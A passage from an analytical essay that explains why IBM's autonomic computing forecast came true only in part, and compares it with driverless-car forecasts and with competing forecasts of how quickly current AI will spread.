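Autonomic computing researchers who reviewed the field after about ten years reached similar conclusions. In January 2010 Dobson and colleagues wrote in the magazine *Computer* that work since 2001 had produced many impressive achievements but had not fulfilled the original vision. They called for a comprehensive method of engineering whole systems.

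In his June 2011 review for IBM, Kephart counted more than 8,000 papers, over 200 patents and nearly 200 conferences or workshops that invited papers on the subject, and he declared the field "alive and well". But few prototypes combined several kinds of self-management, and work on benchmarks had "(mostly) stagnated". Studies of how people work with autonomic systems had never been common and had died out in 2006, even though the programme was meant to relieve operators.

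An outside analyst, James Cassell of Dataquest, identified part of this problem in April 2002, when he told eWeek that suppliers had built some self-managing parts but not the software layer to manage them all together. The gap remained at the end of the 2010s. *A Survey of Methodology in Self-Adaptive Systems Research* (Porter, Rodrigues Filho and Dean, 2020) examined all 210 papers from the field's three main conferences over three years. Most added a controller to one part of a system. The great majority aimed at the fourth of Ganek and Corbi's five levels, and only two touched on the fifth.

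Engineers in industry reported a mixture of full and partial automation. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, surveyed 184 of them, 100 of whom had worked with systems that adapt themselves. Of those 100, 19 said most of these systems were fully automated, 31 said most were partly automated, and 47 reported some of each. One answered "fully-automated till first incident". The researchers recruited people through their own networks, so the figures may not represent the whole industry.

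The 2010 and 2011 reviews also came too early to be final, because Google did not release Kubernetes until 2014. They covered progress towards IBM's design, but a company can get much of what IBM promised from Kubernetes without using that design.

### Missing machine intelligence

IBM's researchers thought they could succeed without fully solving AI. If that was their main mistake, software should have taken over the jobs that need little judgement first, and the others only once AI improved. This is roughly what happened. Kubernetes can work out how many missing copies of a program to replace by subtracting the number running from the number requested, but software rarely diagnosed unfamiliar faults before language models.

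Kephart described some of the difficulties in 2005. A database could have several hundred settings, but a program could learn to tune them quickly enough only if somebody first narrowed them down to one or two dozen. The program also had to experiment, and too many bad experiments would slow a live service. If several components learned at once, each would change the conditions the others were learning about, so their behavior might never stabilize.

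In a 2021 keynote, *Viewing Autonomic Computing through the Lens of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Kephart called the use of utility functions, his own earlier solution, "fundamentally flawed" and proposed AI agents that talk with people as the remedy. In *Autonomic Computing Rebooted* (2025), Parashar called for restarting the field with language models and agents, but still listed trust and stability among the central problems.

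Configuration and restarting needed very little intelligence, yet they arrived in a very different form from the one IBM expected, so a lack of intelligence doesn't explain the difference. More intelligence also hasn't been enough to complete what IBM forecast, since agents in Incident-Arena often failed even after finding the right repair.

### One owner instead of common standards

Another explanation is that nobody could coordinate equipment from many makers, while cloud companies avoided the problem by making their systems uniform. If so, the same function should work better on equipment that one company controls. Facebook's repair software worked better on rack switches than on core devices, many of which ran other companies' software. This is good evidence, but core devices also do a different job, so it isn't conclusive.

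IBM's rivals had little interest in a common standard. At a 2004 conference, an audience member asked how companies would manage systems that reported data in different formats. According to InternetNews' *Self-Managing Systems Not So Self-Evident*, Microsoft's Anders Vinberg replied that management was so specialised that a standard was almost beside the point. Hewlett-Packard's Donald Young thought a standard would help but wasn't essential, while IBM's Jeffrey Frey wanted one. Amazon could help its own computers communicate without other companies' agreement. Jacob Gabrielson, who oversaw thousands of servers there, said it used proprietary software to do so.

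Single organisations solved much of the problem for themselves, although Kephart and Chess had written that the challenge "reaches far beyond a single organization". In 2011 Kephart listed this among the trends researchers had not anticipated. Google, Amazon and Facebook could standardise their own systems, and companies that rented computing had less to manage.

Telephone companies are evidence against this explanation, since they have automated parts of their networks while still buying equipment from many makers. Uniformity also didn't solve diagnosis. Amazon had written the software that deleted DynamoDB's address, but its engineers still had to work out what had happened and repair the record by hand.

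### Whether customers withheld trust

Bucken wrote in 2003 that adopting self-managing systems would take a "leap of faith", because companies would have to change long-established practices. Some later evidence fits this. Managers insisted on an off switch in DB2, and Google had to persuade its own engineers to use Autopilot. Weyns and colleagues asked engineers how they made sure they could trust such systems. Of the 152 techniques the engineers mentioned, 58 were extensive testing, 27 were monitoring and alerts, and 22 were human supervision. Only three were verification, which academic researchers had studied heavily.

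Distrust probably delayed features whose mistakes would be expensive, but it can't explain the absence of products that nobody had managed to build. If distrust had been the main obstacle, finished products should have gone unused, but at the 2004 conference another audience member was still asking when products would appear to back up the hype. Many companies also later moved their systems into data centres run by Amazon or Microsoft, which arguably takes more trust than letting a database divide up its own memory.

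### Whether complexity outran automation

In 2005 Kephart warned that within a few years even the most skilled professionals might be unable to run computer systems if complexity kept growing at the same rate. That didn't happen. In the United States, the number of servers per administrator had been rising.

The argument is more plausible in a weaker form, in which each success in automation lets companies build more complicated systems, which create new work for people. Borg, for example, spared Google's engineers from choosing machines but gave them many settings to choose instead. This version helps explain why operators remained, but not why automation took a different route from IBM's. It is also hard to test without an agreed measure of complexity, because a defender can attribute any remaining work to complexity and any saving to automation.

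### The benchmark problem

David Patterson, who led the recovery-oriented computing project, warned researchers that they needed benchmarks for self-configuration, self-healing and self-protection. Benchmarks encourage progress by letting people compare methods, but nearly all existing benchmarks measured performance. Researchers can score a tuning program by counting transactions per minute, but to score self-healing they have to choose which faults to introduce, decide what counts as recovery and measure how much people helped.

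Kephart made the same complaint in 2005. He suggested that researchers share a prototype and compete on a common problem, as robotics researchers did in the RoboCup football tournament. DARPA later held such competitions for self-protection. But in 2011 Kephart concluded that Patterson had been right and that the field needed to revive its work on benchmarks.

Porter and colleagues found other weaknesses in how researchers tested their ideas. Of the 210 papers, 125 reported entirely positive results and only two reported mostly negative ones. Just 43 compared a system with another real system, and 100 gave too little information for anyone to repeat the work. It is hard to tell from such papers which methods are best.

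Poor measurement explains why the research was weak better than it explains what companies built. Microsoft and Facebook could measure their own downtime and repair costs, so they developed self-healing systems without waiting for a public benchmark.

### A forecast that was also advertising

Some people thought from the start that the forecast was partly marketing. Udell (2002), in *IBM's autonomic umbrella*, called "autonomic" a marketing term that "encompasses everything and nothing in particular". Gartner's analysts, quoted by Buckley, described eLiza as "astute PR". At the 2004 conference, Frey claimed that IBM's mainframes had been doing autonomic computing for two decades, which made the term sound like a new label for existing technology.

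In 2002, IBM set up an advisory board of eight academics and five industry experts. The board recommended showing that autonomic computing was "radical, revolutionary, world-changing" and that interest in it was "not just IBM hype".

Marketing helps explain why IBM's forecasts were so ambitious and had so few dates, but not why the registries and negotiations failed. IBM also paid for serious research. About 100 of its researchers worked on the programme, it funded about 100 person-years of academics' time, and Kephart published frank lists of unsolved problems.

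### Four kinds of error

A forecast of automation can be wrong about what machines will be able to do, when they will do it, how engineers will achieve it, or what will happen to people's jobs.

IBM's clearest error was about how systems would come to manage themselves. It expected components from different makers to find each other and negotiate, but the successful systems relied on uniform machines and central control. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) points out that proving a technology won't happen requires ruling out every possible version of it, including versions nobody has imagined. Somebody who correctly predicted in 2001 that IBM's negotiating components would fail could easily have wrongly concluded that self-configuration would fail too.

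IBM was largely right that systems would be able to configure, tune and restart themselves. It was too optimistic in expecting them to diagnose faults and follow plain-language goals without major advances in AI.

Timing is harder to judge because no single date could be right for both Google and most other companies. In 2003, suppliers said that workable products would start to appear in three to five years, or between 2006 and 2008. For cluster management, that forecast was slightly late for Google, which was using Borg internally by about 2005, and at least six years early for most other companies, which had to wait until 2014 for Kubernetes.

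IBM was wrong about jobs mostly because Horn had greatly overestimated how much labour computing already needed.

### How accurate other forecasts have been

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that most technology forecasts look only three to five years ahead and that there are hardly any studies of accuracy over longer periods. One exception is Albright's 2002 review of forecasts that experts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. This suggests that forecasters can do fairly well on computing, but IBM's forecast also depended on rival companies agreeing on standards, which is hard to predict from hardware trends.

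Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a tendency among experts to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, so the predicted date keeps moving later. Early forecasters also underestimated how hard perception and common sense would be.

More recently, forecasters have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Some participants were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the institute reported in a summary of the results that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters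 more than experts.

One-year forecasts were less lopsided. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 88%; the actual score was 81%. Forecasters underestimated performance on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. The State of AI Report, which publishes and grades its own predictions for the year ahead, counted 33 of 69 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

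These results don't support a simple correction, such as doubling the predicted time to every AI advance. Doubling would have improved some of the old forecasts of human-level AI but made the 2022 forecasts even worse.

### What happened to driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known other case of forecasting machine autonomy. Failed predictions go back at least to 1958, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* also lists one from 2016. In the 1990s the computer engineer Gordon Bell had a bet with the AI researcher Raj Reddy about whether a self-driving production car would be available by 2003, which Bell and Jim Gray mentioned in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*. Car and taxi companies later made forecasts of their own:

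| Who and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of driverless cars in ride services by 2021 | No such service; Argo AI, which Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | People still drove nearly all of them |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; a small service opened in 2025 |

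The technology did eventually work. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 a week across six American metropolitan areas in February 2026. Weekly rides therefore doubled about every seven months. A forecaster who saw the missed deadlines in 2022 and expected another decade of disappointment would also have been wrong.

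Forecasts of self-driving cars, like those of autonomic computing, were wrong about how the technology would arrive. Many people expected to buy cars that could drive anywhere. Waymo instead manages its own fleet in areas it has mapped in detail, which gives it some of the control over conditions that Google has in a data centre.

Waymo also still needs people. When a car is unsure what to do, it can ask remote staff for help. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers took too long, and some cars blocked the road while they waited. Similar backlogs had slowed Amazon's recovery two months earlier.

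Restarting the wrong program in a data centre does little harm, so automatic restarts were useful even with frequent false alarms. Driverless cars, by contrast, had to be extremely reliable before they could spread, because collisions are irreversible.

### Two readings of current AI

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will follow the same pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's effects would unfold over decades, as electricity's did because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and work to get the full benefit of electric motors. They distinguished between inventing better AI, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. They expected adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and thought that much human work would become supervising AI.

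Self-healing fits this account well, since companies with older software had to rewrite it before automatic restarts could help them much.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes much faster change. In March 2027, AI becomes better at programming than the best human programmers. An AI company uses it to speed up AI research, and each improved AI speeds up the research further. By the end of the year, AI is far more capable than people at nearly everything. If this is right, IBM's programme is a poor comparison, because better memory tuning in DB2 didn't help anyone build a better fault detector, while a general AI model can work on both and on its own successor.

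The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, though its valuation was below the prediction. Progress on METR's time horizon for an 80% success rate was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. It was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group originally published, but that graph contained an error. In December 2025 the group put the full automation of programming about three years later than it had in April, then moved its estimates earlier again in 2026.

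One wrong assumption can matter more than several good ones. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson's earlier forecasts, which found that they were close on company spending and the price of computing but badly underestimated improvements in algorithms. The present dispute depends heavily on a similar assumption about how much AI will speed up AI research.

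Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply to rapid gains on tests is that an agent with high scores still needs permission to act. A hospital, for example, still has to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, connect it to the hospital's systems and check its work. The failed repairs in Incident-Arena support this argument.

The best counterargument is that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. They control their own computers, employ experts and can tolerate failed experiments. Google, for example, benefited from Borg for about a decade before most companies could use anything similar. Agents can also use the tools people already use, so they may not need the common standards that IBM never got. But Google had trouble persuading even its own engineers to adopt Autopilot, and AI researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, however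 quickly AI writes the code.

Ordinary adoption figures can't settle the dispute yet. In a joint article in November 2025, people from both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, and that such systems would not. Other observations would be more useful:

| What to observe | If AI remains a normal technology | If general AI breaks the pattern |
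|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research as AI does more of it | Increases, then levels off as other limits take over | Keeps increasing |
| An agent's first weeks in an unfamiliar company | It needs a lot of adaptation by people | It learns the systems largely by itself |
| Time between passing a strict repair test and working without approval | Years, especially where mistakes are costly | Months, even in cautious organisations |
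| Human corrections when new kinds of fault appear | Remain common | Become rare |

Progress currently favours the faster reading. METR estimated in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and by November 2026 its estimate was about half that. But larger budgets could explain some of that acceleration, and time horizons don't measure how much companies allow AI to do. The scenario's March 2027 date will soon provide another test. If AI misses it by a year, the timing was wrong, but research could still accelerate as the scenario describes.

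### The limits of one case

Autonomic computing is only one case, and anyone who chooses it as an example today already knows how it turned out. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two readings of AI are equally likely, and that a history like IBM's would be twice as likely if the slower reading were right. Learning about IBM should raise the forecaster's confidence in the slower reading from 50% to 67%. But if somebody searched through dozens of automation programmes for one that developed slowly, they would probably have found one whichever reading was right, so the forecaster should stay close to 50%.

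A fairer test would set both the list of automation programmes and the scoring rules before anyone knew the results. The rules matter because they can decide the outcome. IBM's forecast succeeded if the criterion is whether software can restart failed programs without human help, but it failed if the criterion is whether components from different makers negotiate with each other.
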